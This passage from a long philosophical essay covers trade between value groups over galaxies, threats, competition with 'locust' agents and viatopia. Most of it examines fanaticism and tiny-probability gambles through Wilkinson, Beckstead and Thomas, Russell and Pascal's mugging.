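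Together, the two small groups own a tenth of the Milky Way, which the majority wants more than distant galaxies. They can trade their share for the majority's 90% of everywhere else. If each group receives resources in proportion to what it gives up, the holders of the correct view get a tenth of that 90%, which brings their total to 10% and the value of the future to 0.10. The table shows how this result depends on the assumptions.

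| What happens | Value of the future |
|---|---|
| Nobody trades | 0.01 |
| The majority trades all its distant galaxies | 0.10 |
| The majority trades only half of them | 0.055 |
| The majority trades, and its members own the monument builders' 9% too | almost 1 |
| The majority comes to want every galaxy for itself | 0.01 |

The main obstacle to a near-best future in this example is the monument builders, who compete for the same galaxies. Forethought's rough guess for real people has the same proportions as the example. Among people whose wishes grow in proportion to resources, the share who are altruists might be about ten times their share of the whole population. The altruists would still have to agree about what is good.

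Two groups that each want every galaxy can sometimes both get what they value from the same one. Hedonists and people who value wisdom might create minds that are both blissful and wise. Soares imagines a bargain with aliens who care about tiny molecular shapes. Humans build their computers with those shapes in them, and in return the aliens run their own computations in a way that produces joyful conscious life. Each side gives up very little, and the universe becomes many times more valuable to both.

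Such bargains are less likely when two groups each want a very precise arrangement of matter. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who value the worship of different gods may find no activity that satisfies both, while either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist.

### An AI that is only partly utilitarian

The Effective Altruism Forum post on utopia and doom estimated that an AI devoted to total utilitarianism would create at least 10¹⁵ times as much value as one that serves ordinary human values. A commenter proposed a compromise in which the AI is guided partly by utilitarian values. This might be about half as valuable as the fully utilitarian AI but much more likely, because developers face political pressure to include many views. Sharing influence would also make losing the race to build advanced AI less disastrous, which could reduce the pressure to cut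 corners on safety.

The author first rejected this because a world with ten billion people per star is almost worthless by comparison. The commenter replied that he meant a stronger compromise. The AI might devote half of the universe to utilitarian aims, nearly all of the other half to a different value that also grows with resources, and a few planets to ordinary human wishes. The author then conceded that his framework was wrong, and now thought that expected value depended mainly on how much influence utilitarianism would have over the AI's values.

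Suppose a fully utilitarian AI has a 1% chance and is worth 1, while a partly utilitarian one has a 10% chance and is worth 0.5. They contribute 0.01 and 0.05 to expected value, so near-best futures supply only a sixth of the total. MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% is an average, so it doesn't show how much of the expected value comes from near-best futures. An average of 10% could come from a 10% chance of the best feasible future and no value otherwise, in which case near-best futures would provide all the expected value. It could also come from a guarantee that a tenth of all resources will go to the best use, in which case near-best futures would provide none.

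Another participant doubted that such an even compromise would happen. A superintelligence might have little moral uncertainty, and so no reason to divide its resources among several views. If an AI did represent moral views as a kind of parliament, the majority might decide everything. Someone with half the power might also insist on half the resources, even without much use for them. The commenter who had proposed the partly utilitarian AI became less confident, and came to suspect that neither kind of AI was more than ten times as important as the other.

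He also noted that the value utilitarians get may not be proportional to their influence. If everyone else is easy to satisfy, utilitarians might need only 5% of the influence to get more than half of what they want. Ensuring that some compromise happens could then be more useful than raising their share from 5% to 10%.

### Threats, bans and bad timing

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he has fewer resources to devote to what he values. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources this way even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

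Threats that are carried out could greatly reduce the value of the future. In the trading example, suppose one of the other groups spends 1% of all resources on creating suffering. If suffering takes the same resources to produce as happiness but counts ten times as much, the top of MacAskill's suggested range, the value of the future falls from 0.10 to zero. Forethought examines how such losses would affect different moral views.

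| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If society prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, and bads are subtracted before it applies | Mostly great is likely, unless bads weigh heavily | Mostly great is likely |
| Value has a ceiling, and goods and bads count separately | Probably no better than extinction, and perhaps worse | Mostly great is likely |
| Linear | Uncertain, and unlikely if bads weigh heavily | Still uncertain, because rivals compete for resources |

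Preventing threats therefore helps on most of these views, but Forethought isn't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. There is little public research on the problem, partly because discussing threats could encourage people to make them.

Concentrated power could also make the best future less likely. A dictator can ignore a minority that has nothing to trade, and a small ruling group may not include anyone with the correct view. Majority rule can cause a similar problem if most voters ban something they don't care for but a minority values enormously. Permanent decisions made too early could rule out the best outcomes, and so could beliefs that spread because they are catchy, whether or not they are true.

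Self-interest might produce some of what would make a future great, even if nobody aimed at one. People seeking their own wealth have made the world much richer, and people seeking their own wellbeing might similarly fill it with good lives. But self-interest gives nobody a reason to create happy strangers, and the best experiences may be possible only for minds so different from ours that no present person could become one. Future people will also pursue knowledge because it is useful, but they will probably produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake, just as someone who buys books to read will own fewer than a collector.

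### Could competition wear good values away?

Trade helps people with good values only if they still have something to trade. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) asks whether they would lose out to more ruthless rivals even if humanity solved the alignment problem. He distinguishes this from races that leave every participant worse off, such as civilizations burning vast resources to settle galaxies slightly sooner. He is fairly optimistic that better technology will help participants in such races agree to slow down, since they would all prefer to.

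His greater worry concerns what AI researchers call the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which holds that people with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use. For example, a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants paperclips can gather resources in the same way and then use them for happy minds. The assumption fails if the winning strategy destroys what the utilitarian cares about.

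Carlsmith gives the example of a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A utilitarian competing with it can't do the same without wasting the galaxy, and can't bargain for restraint because the locust wants only consumption. Good agents might also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, have to protect fragile humans, or stop to think about whether their plans cause suffering.

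As a remedy, Carlsmith considers preventing locusts from arising or gaining power, perhaps by limiting reproduction, weapons or the settlement of space. Such control could produce tyranny or stagnation, but he concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of it, at least against locust-like values.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought he was overestimating the danger. The commenter put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space warfare at about 80%, so leaving locusts unchecked would lose perhaps 20% of the expected value. If F is 0.1, that would reduce it to 0.08, a small loss compared with what humanity loses by failing to aim at the best future. The commenter accepted that strong controls would be needed where defence is weak or its strength is unknown. He also warned that a small group might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state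 of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

Competition might preserve some good things on its own. Carlsmith notes that locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and that consciousness may accompany any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) asks whether human values could survive among many competing AIs. A critic of the version of the talk on LessWrong read parts of it as suggesting that competition after AGI might favour friendship, play and curiosity, and denied that it would. Human evolution produced affection and cooperation, but mostly among people of similar strength, so it is a poor guide to how powerful AIs would treat much weaker beings.

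### Viatopia

MacAskill wants society to aim for viatopia rather than choose a utopia now. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes it as an intermediate stage in which society is heading towards a near-best outcome, even if nobody yet knows what that outcome would look like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still tell that a good education will help. One possible viatopia is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed earlier. Humanity would first make itself safe, then take its time to debate what a flourishing society would be.

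Past utopias often look dreadful to later generations, and MacAskill expects the same of today's. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he warns that locking in the best current guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them. He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the writer Kevin Kelly calls *protopianism*, because superintelligence will create many large problems at once. Society will face choices such as whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and making them requires some idea of where society is going.

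MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. It also includes keeping a wide range of futures possible, encouraging people to examine their values, arranging public debate so that better arguments win, and making these arrangements hard to overturn.

Viatopia is by definition on track for a near-best future, so the idea raises h only if conditions like these lead to one. The conditions could also conflict, since arrangements that nobody can easily overturn may close off options. People also disagree about which options are worth keeping. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might contain nothing that people now care about, even if it involved a lot of moral reflection.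 Supporters of a "worthy successor" think that great futures must be radically different from humanity today. He suggests that the two camps might be able to trade.

The timing of such trades also matters. Forethought observes that people who bargained now might be content with goods they soon have enough of, but might want ever more resources once they were very rich. Reflection with the help of superintelligence could have the same effect. In the trading example, if the majority came to want every galaxy before any deal took place, the value of the future would be 0.01 instead of 0.10. Early bargaining would avoid that loss, but it would divide the universe according to who holds power now and what they want before they have had much chance to reflect.

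## When does preferring a chance of the best future become fanatical?

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such views can seem fanatical for this reason.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, gives the word an exact meaning. Fanaticism is the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V large enough to make the risky option better than the safe one:

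risky option: value V with probability ε, value 0 otherwise

safe option: value v for certain

The definition covers every probability, however small, so preferring one long shot doesn't make someone a fanatic. A person could take the 0.001% gamble but refuse every gamble with a chance below one in a billion. A fanatic could also refuse the 0.001% gamble if the prize were too small. Suppose value is proportional to the fifth root of welfare, and the best future contains 10²² times the welfare of common-sense utopia. The best future is then about 25,000 times as valuable, so a 0.001% chance of it is worth only a quarter as much as the utopia. But a fifth root has no upper limit, so a large enough prize would still justify the gamble at any probability above zero.

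Wilkinson points out that the losing outcome, with value 0, can be a world full of happy lives rather than extinction, because only the differences between outcomes matter. Fanaticism therefore also covers a rich civilization spending a little of its wealth on a tiny chance of something far better. That seems much less shocking than risking everyone's life at the same odds, so some of the horror at the original gamble may come from what happens when it fails.

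Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, divides fanaticism into two ideas: some things are extremely good, and a tiny chance of them can be worth a large sacrifice. He also defines a negative version, on which a sure loss can be better than a tiny chance of a much greater one. People reason like this in ordinary life. In his example, a woman with a slight cough misses her mother's birthday because she might have COVID and infect her grandfather. Fanaticism sets no lower limit on the chances that can justify such a sacrifice. It concerns only which option is better and leaves open whether anyone should take it.

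### Break-even chances

A future's value on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future equals its break-even chance. The table gives this chance for the three acceptable futures on a linear view and for common-sense utopia on a view with a low ceiling.

| Guaranteed future | How much better the best future is | Break-even chance | Is a 0.001% gamble better? | Is a 10% gamble better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
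| Common-sense utopia | An equally good society around each of 10²² stars | 1 in 10²² | Yes | Yes |
| Ten billion per star | 10¹⁵ times as much value from every star | 1 in 10¹⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| Pretty Good | 100 times as much value from the same resources | 1 in 100 | No | Yes |
| Common-sense utopia, low ceiling | A quarter more value | 8 in 10 | No | No |

The first row counts only stars, using MacAskill's figure of 10²² within humanity's reach. If the best future also got 10¹⁵ times as much value from each star, the break-even chance for common-sense utopia would fall to about 1 in 10³⁷. The second row uses the estimate from the Effective Altruism Forum post on utopia and doom. If people with ordinary values used even 1% of their starlight for simulated people, that break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 100.

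The charge of fanaticism therefore requires both a vast gap in value and a tiny chance. People don't usually call it fanatical to fund ten research projects in the hope that one will succeed. Someone who prefers a 10% chance of the best future to a guaranteed Pretty Good future accepts similar odds and believes that the best future is more than ten times as good. A critic can deny that the best future is that much better, or object to a 90% risk of killing everyone, but neither objection is about tiny probabilities.

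Even if humanity has a 10% chance of a near-best future, a single donor or researcher may change that chance by very little, so one person's decision can still involve tiny probabilities. In an extreme case that Russell takes from Bostrom's estimates of future lives, lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ would be better, on a standard utilitarian view, than directly saving 100,000 people.

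Some small contributions add up, however. If a million people each raise the chance of a near-best future by one in ten million, together they raise it by ten percentage points, and each is in much the same position as a voter. But if all eight billion people alive each lowered existential risk by one part in 10²⁴, the total reduction would be less than one part in a hundred trillion. The second case is much closer to what people find fanatical.

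### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that refusing every such bet is harder than it looks. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth, so the expected number of years grows by a factor of 9.99.

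| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, yet someone who accepts them all gives up a certain year of life and almost certainly dies that night.

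Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how good gambles are has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory ranks even a tiny chance of a huge enough prize above any sure good, which is essentially Wilkinson's fanaticism. A *timid* theory implies that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in the chance of winning it, however strictly one defines "slight". A *non-transitive* theory allows a series of gambles in which each is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

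The proof follows the same steps as the story. If a theory isn't timid, some larger prize always justifies the next slight cut in probability. A finite number of these cuts leads from certainty to any probability above zero. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the theory is reckless. The cuts can't keep shrinking so that the probability never falls below some threshold, because once the probability is close enough to the threshold, one slight cut reaches it and another goes below it.

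A timid person might value T years of life at T / (T + 100), which never exceeds 1. She accepts the first five trades, which give her a 99.5% chance of living 100,000 years. She refuses the sixth, which offers a million years but lowers her chance to 99.4%. She would refuse it however many years the devil offered, even 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, because 100,000 years already gives her almost all the value that extra life can.

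The devil's prizes soon become far larger than any real future. Suppose the trades start with a guaranteed common-sense utopia and each one multiplies the value by ten. After 22 trades, there is still a 97.8% chance of getting a future 10²² times as valuable as that utopia. Few people who accept a linear view would hesitate to make those trades.

To bring the chance down to 0.001% in the same 22 trades, each trade would have to cut it by about 41%. If each trade cut the chance by only a thousandth, it would take about 11,500 trades, and each would raise the prize by less than half a percent. A person could refuse such trades without being timid, since she might still accept a slight cut in the chance for a much larger increase in the prize. The trilemma applies to any complete theory of gambles, but it doesn't force anyone to prefer the 0.001% gamble to common-sense utopia.

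### The case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks people should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. In his opening case, Dyson's Wager, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on speculative research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, expected value theory favours the research on a total view.

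This result conflicts with Wilkinson's intuition, but he cites evidence that intuitions about probability are unreliable. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. Many people consider an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This evidence also weakens the case for fanaticism, because people who ignore small differences in probability will accept the devil's 0.1% cuts too easily.

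His first positive argument is a chain of trades like the devil's. His second is about the size of the prizes. Suppose a theory ranks a 10% chance of a million happy lives above a 9.9% chance of any number of happy lives. If the theory treats prizes of every size alike, it must also rank a 10% chance of *one* happy life above a 9.9% chance of any number, which makes it absurdly sensitive to a small difference in probability. If it doesn't, it ranks some pairs of gambles differently even though they have the same probabilities and the same ratio between their prizes. People who believe in a ceiling will readily accept that rankings can change with scale, so this argument is unlikely to persuade them.

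The third argument concerns events in distant places. Suppose the curve with a low ceiling, x / (x + 0.25), applies to all the welfare in the universe, measured in common-sense utopias. People here can choose between two projects. A galaxy beyond their influence may also contain welfare, but they don't know how much.

| | 90% chance | 0.3% chance | 9.7% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
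| Second project | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| First project and galaxy | 1,000,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second project and galaxy | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the galaxy were empty, the first project would be far better, with an expected value of 0.9 against 0.003. With the galaxy included, the second project is slightly better, at 0.9007 against 0.9000, even though it has one three-hundredth of the chance of creating one ten-thousandth as much welfare. This is because, in the most likely case, the galaxy has already brought the universe close to the ceiling.

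Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has some such case, unless it discounts or ignores faraway welfare. Wilkinson adapts an objection that Derek Parfit made famous, using ancient Egypt instead of a galaxy. It seems absurd that people might have to study the welfare of ancient Egyptians before deciding which project to support now. A theory that caps only the difference humanity makes can exclude the Egyptians' welfare, but it can conflict with stochastic dominance.

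Wilkinson's fourth argument, the Indology Objection, concerns people who know how they would rank two options after learning more, but can't rank them that way now. Suppose someone prefers one unit of value for certain to a 1% chance of 10,000 units, whatever the rest of history contains. Her uncertainty about the value of the rest of history follows a two-sided exponential distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1,000 units. The risky option then makes the world's total value more likely to reach any given level. For example, the total has a 7.7% chance of reaching at least 2,000 units with the risky option and a 6.8% chance with the safe one.

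By stochastic dominance, she should prefer the risky option now, even though she knows she would prefer the safe one whatever historians told her. The same conflict arises for much smaller chances of winning the prize if her uncertainty is wider and the prize is larger. She could avoid the conflict by letting her ranking depend on the rest of history, but then she would face the objection about ancient Egypt.

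Beckstead and Thomas add an argument that applies to people who think a reckless theory *might* be true. Suppose someone handles moral uncertainty by maximizing a weighted average of the values that different theories assign, with 99% of the weight on a theory with a ceiling on value and 1% on a linear one. The linear part of the average still grows without limit, so a big enough prize can outweigh anything, and her preferences are reckless. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result may count against averaging rather than support recklessness.

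### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) shows how a clever stranger could exploit a reckless person. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues the story, in which a man in a dark alley claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a one in ten quadrillion chance that the man is telling the truth, his expected gain is 100 happy days, which are worth more than most wallets.

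Greater doubt may not protect Pascal, because the mugger can promise more. Pascal can safely refuse only if, as the promises grow, his belief in them falls fast enough to keep the expected reward below the value of his wallet. That may often be reasonable, since an enormous promise is a sign of fraud. In Russell's sequel, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value, and the two discuss how much this would help him plan against future muggings.

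If such a stranger claimed that he alone could bring about the best future, a linear view would favour staking a guaranteed common-sense utopia on his word as long as he had more than a 1 in 10²² chance of being right. Few people can be sure enough that a claim is false to put its chance below that. But this result depends as much on how people estimate tiny chances as on their theory of value, and it doesn't affect someone who has good evidence for a 10% chance.

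### Prizes without a limit

The mugging makes recklessness look foolish, but a determined fanatic could accept handing over the wallet. A more serious objection is that recklessness contradicts principles that fanatics would want to keep. In the standard example, the *St Petersburg gamble*, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is two units of value if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds one unit to the expected value (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), so the total is infinite.

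A person who maximizes expected value should therefore prefer the gamble to any finite prize, including every prize it can yield. Suppose two such gambles, A and B, use separate coins. Whatever B yields, she would swap it for a turn at A. She would do so even if B had yielded 2¹⁰⁰ units, although A has a three in four chance of yielding four units or less. This seems to imply that A is better than B, even though the two gambles are identical.

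Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on expected value. On a reckless theory, for any prize there is a second so good that a one in two chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so good that a one in four chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A single gamble that offers all these prizes at those chances is better than each of its possible outcomes. A reckless theory can avoid this result only by rejecting an even more basic principle, that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The timid theories they examine don't have this problem.

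In *Better impossibility result for unbounded utilities* (2022), a proof that MacAskill cites, Paul Christiano argues that any theory on which value is unbounded conflicts with very weak assumptions about gambles. One argument of this kind uses the prizes 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, each more than twice as good as the last. A gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 1, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 9, and so on. Replacing each prize with a coin toss between the next prize and nothing is an improvement, because an even chance of 3 is better than 1, an even chance of 9 is better than 3, and so on. The new gamble should therefore be better.

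But it offers a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 9, and so on. This is the original gamble without its smallest prize, so it is also worse. Anyone who accepts unbounded value has to deny either that improving every prize improves a gamble or that removing a prize makes one worse. If value has a ceiling, the prizes can't keep more than doubling forever, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

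These paradoxes arise only if there is no limit to how valuable a prize can be. If the best possible future is worth 10²² common-sense utopias, no prize in a St Petersburg gamble can be worth more than that, and the gamble's expected value falls from infinity to about 74 utopias. The gamble is then worse than many of its own prizes, as one would expect. A linear view of the futures humanity could reach is therefore consistent if one is certain about the limit. If there is even a small chance that physics allows more, the paradoxes return.

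*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory breaks when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational when it leads to paradox or bad results. This is a natural reaction to a prize of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years, but it gives no reason to abandon the theory when the choice is between an acceptable future and a 10% chance of one a hundred times as good.

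### Do the arguments for fanaticism survive?

The same unlimited gambles also create problems for the arguments in favour of fanaticism. The argument from distant galaxies relies on *separability*, the principle that adding the same unaffected background to two options never changes which is better. Russell proves that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters.

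His proof uses three lotteries, W, X and Y. W is the St Petersburg gamble, with prizes in happy lives. X has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. Each prize is one life smaller than the matching prize in W, so W is better by stochastic dominance. Y has the same prizes and chances as X, so W is better than Y too. An extra coin flip determines which prizes of X and Y occur together.

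| Extra coin, and toss on which the first heads appears | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, first toss | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads, second toss | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads, third toss | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Tails, first toss | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails, second toss | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails, third toss | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Suppose one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. W is better than X and better than Y, so separability implies that W in both places is better than X here and Y there. But the table shows that the two arrangements always produce the same number of lives. Since stochastic dominance is hard to give up, Russell concludes that separability is false in general, or that something besides the number of lives matters.

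This removes the general principle behind the argument, but a weaker one may be enough. Kosonen lists several sets of principles that imply fanaticism in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, including one that combines stochastic dominance with a restricted form of separability. The distant galaxy example has only three possible cases, so Russell's infinite lotteries don't make its result any less strange. Wilkinson argues in a later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, that the premises of the Egyptology argument withstand Russell's objection.

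The Indology Objection has a more serious problem. It assumes that if one option would not be better than another whatever we learned, then it isn't better now. The problem arises when we compare two St Petersburg gambles that use separate coins, where one gamble is sweetened so that it always pays an extra unit. Once the sweetened gamble has paid out, an expected-value maximizer would prefer the other, whatever the prize. So the sweetened gamble isn't better after we learn its result, and by the assumption it isn't better beforehand. But stochastic dominance implies that the sweetened gamble is better beforehand.

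Russell shows that every fanatical theory faces this conflict. Stochastic dominance and the assumption about learning together rule out fanaticism. Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism uses both, along with a principle about unaffected backgrounds, so its three premises can't all be true. Russell isn't persuaded by either the argument for fanaticism or the one against it. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he calls all the consistent views very strange.

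### When even the best future is not enough

Recklessness may also undermine the reason for pursuing the best feasible future. If a tiny chance of a huge finite prize is better than a sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that a reckless theory ranks any chance of infinite value above any guaranteed finite future, including the best one.

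This may not change much in practice today, because a flourishing civilization would be in the best position to discover whether infinite value is possible. But it would change people's reasons in odd ways. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking would be to live long enough for someone to find a way to give you infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would hardly matter.

The two aims could later conflict. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to create an extremely good utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure will make them more certain that it is hopeless, but they will continue unless they become completely certain, which may never happen.

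## What must one accept in order to avoid fanaticism?

Fanaticism implies that a civilization should spend its resources on an almost hopeless search for infinite value. People can avoid this conclusion by capping value, ignoring very small chances, choosing more cautiously, or denying that every two prospects can be ranked. These rules give different answers to the choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of the best future, and all of them have strange results in other cases.

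### A ceiling on value

If value has a low ceiling, so that common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the utopia is far better than the 0.001% gamble. But it is also better than a 70% chance of the best future, even though that gamble would probably succeed.

*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) rejects the ceiling for this reason, although it opposes fanaticism. In its example, a donor can save a thousand lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research seems clearly better. But under a ceiling, if saving the thousand lives would already bring the world very close to the limit, the research could add almost nothing more, so the donor should save the thousand.

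Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss with a similar result. Heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life, and tails brings an hour of misery. A second version increases the happy life to 10⁸⁰ years but adds one second to the misery. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra years.

The same thing happens with whole futures. Take the curve x / (x + 0.25), which gives common-sense utopia its value of 0.8, and suppose that any surviving civilization lasts a billion years and that a coin toss will lead to either the ten-billion-per-star future or extinction. One could improve the good outcome to the best feasible future or, in the bad outcome, give one person a little more life before extinction, as happy as life in the utopia. The good outcome already has 2 × 10²⁰ times the utopia's welfare, so improving it can add only about 1.25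 × 10⁻²¹ to its value. The utopia contains 10²⁰ years of life, so one extra year for the person adds about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ to the value of the bad outcome. The two improvements are equally valuable if the person gets about eleven extra days.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue against every theory on which a slight loss of probability can outweigh any increase in the prize. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An upgrade would make the machine save 10,000, except that in one activation out of a hundred it would save only 999. The next upgrade raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number in the bad case to 998. Each upgrade saves ten times as many lives in the likelier case and at worst loses one life. After a thousand upgrades, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, and the machine saves nobody in the bad case. Someone who thinks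 no number of lives at 9.9% is better than 1,000 lives at 10% must refuse at least one of these upgrades or give up transitivity.

A ceiling on the world's total value can even make a tiny chance of a tiny gain better than near certainty of an enormous one. In another of Barrett's examples, the world almost certainly contains 10¹⁰ people, but there is a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance that it contains only you. One option adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is big, and the other adds a single life if it is small. If 10¹⁰ lives is close enough to the ceiling, the second option is better.

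Someone could say that every happy life adds equal value, but that the *utility* of that value, meaning its weight in decisions, levels off as the total grows. This avoids saying that additional lives are worth less, but it gives the same answers in all these cases because the same curve determines the choice.

### Counting only the difference one makes

One can stop distant lives from affecting the choice by applying the ceiling only to the difference one's own action makes. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. A fair coin determines how good the world will be, and x is a small positive number.

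| | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, while B gives it an even chance of 10 or slightly more than 20. B is better by stochastic dominance. But someone who dislikes risk in the difference she makes may prefer A because it guarantees an improvement of 10.

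If she values a difference by its square root, she prefers A as long as x is below 20. (The paper's figure of 2.5 is too low.) The problem can be far worse if the value of a difference has a ceiling. If she values a difference d at d / (d + 10), A has a value of 0.5, while B's value is always below 0.5. She therefore prefers A however large x is, even if B offers an even chance of the best feasible future and A offers nothing close to it.

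People who reason this way can also defeat their shared aim. Greaves and colleagues imagine Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. Each risky project saves four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. Each man dislikes the risk of achieving nothing, so both choose the safe project. Together they save four lives and do two small harms. If both had taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four lives without the harm.

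The paper's conclusion applies only to benevolence, the wish for the world to go better. Someone might still have other reasons to want a reliable personal achievement, such as wanting a meaningful life. But if a donor calls existential risk work too risky because her own money will almost certainly change nothing, she is avoiding risk to her own achievement. If she were averse to risk in how the world turns out, she could have more reason to help prevent a catastrophe.

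An online essay, *Better difference-making views*, discusses ways to repair such preferences. One is to sort each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them. Doing nothing then gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x, so B correctly ranks above A. Another is to stop treating inaction as the only baseline. Most views of the second kind make the comparison between two options depend on whether a third is available. They could also favour risky bets on the far future even more strongly than ordinary expected value does, which would make them a poor defence against fanaticism.

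### Ignoring very small chances

Another rule leaves value unlimited but ignores any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a 1714 letter, and Smith (2014) and Monton (2019) have defended versions of it. With a threshold of 0.01%, the 0.001% chance of the best future is ignored, so the utopia ranks higher.

The result depends on what counts as a single outcome. A guaranteed common-sense utopia could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability far below one in 10,000. If each detailed history is a separate outcome, the rule ignores them all, and the guaranteed utopia counts as no better than extinction.

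Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with *tail discounting*. The revised rule orders a prospect's possible results from worst to best and removes a slice of probability from each end, each as large as the threshold. It ranks prospects by the expected value of what remains and uses the slices only to break ties. Dividing a result into finer descriptions no longer matters, because the rule depends on the total chance of doing at least that well.

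This version still has a sharp cutoff. With a threshold of one in 10,000 and a prize worth 10²² common-sense utopias, a gamble with a 0.0099% chance of the prize is worth nothing. At 0.0101%, a one-in-a-million chance of the prize lies outside the ignored slice, so the gamble is worth about 10¹⁶ utopias. A lower threshold would move the cutoff without removing it. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold would exclude only the objectionable long shots, though they allow that a vague one might help.

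Tail discounting can also fail to exclude the long shots that most concern its supporters. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 lives or fund research with a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. Tail discounting favours saving the 1,000. Now suppose there is already a 1% chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever the donor does. The research raises this chance to 1% plus 1 in 10¹⁸, and both probabilities are far above the threshold. The increase therefore counts in full, as 10⁹ expected lives, and the donor should fund the research.

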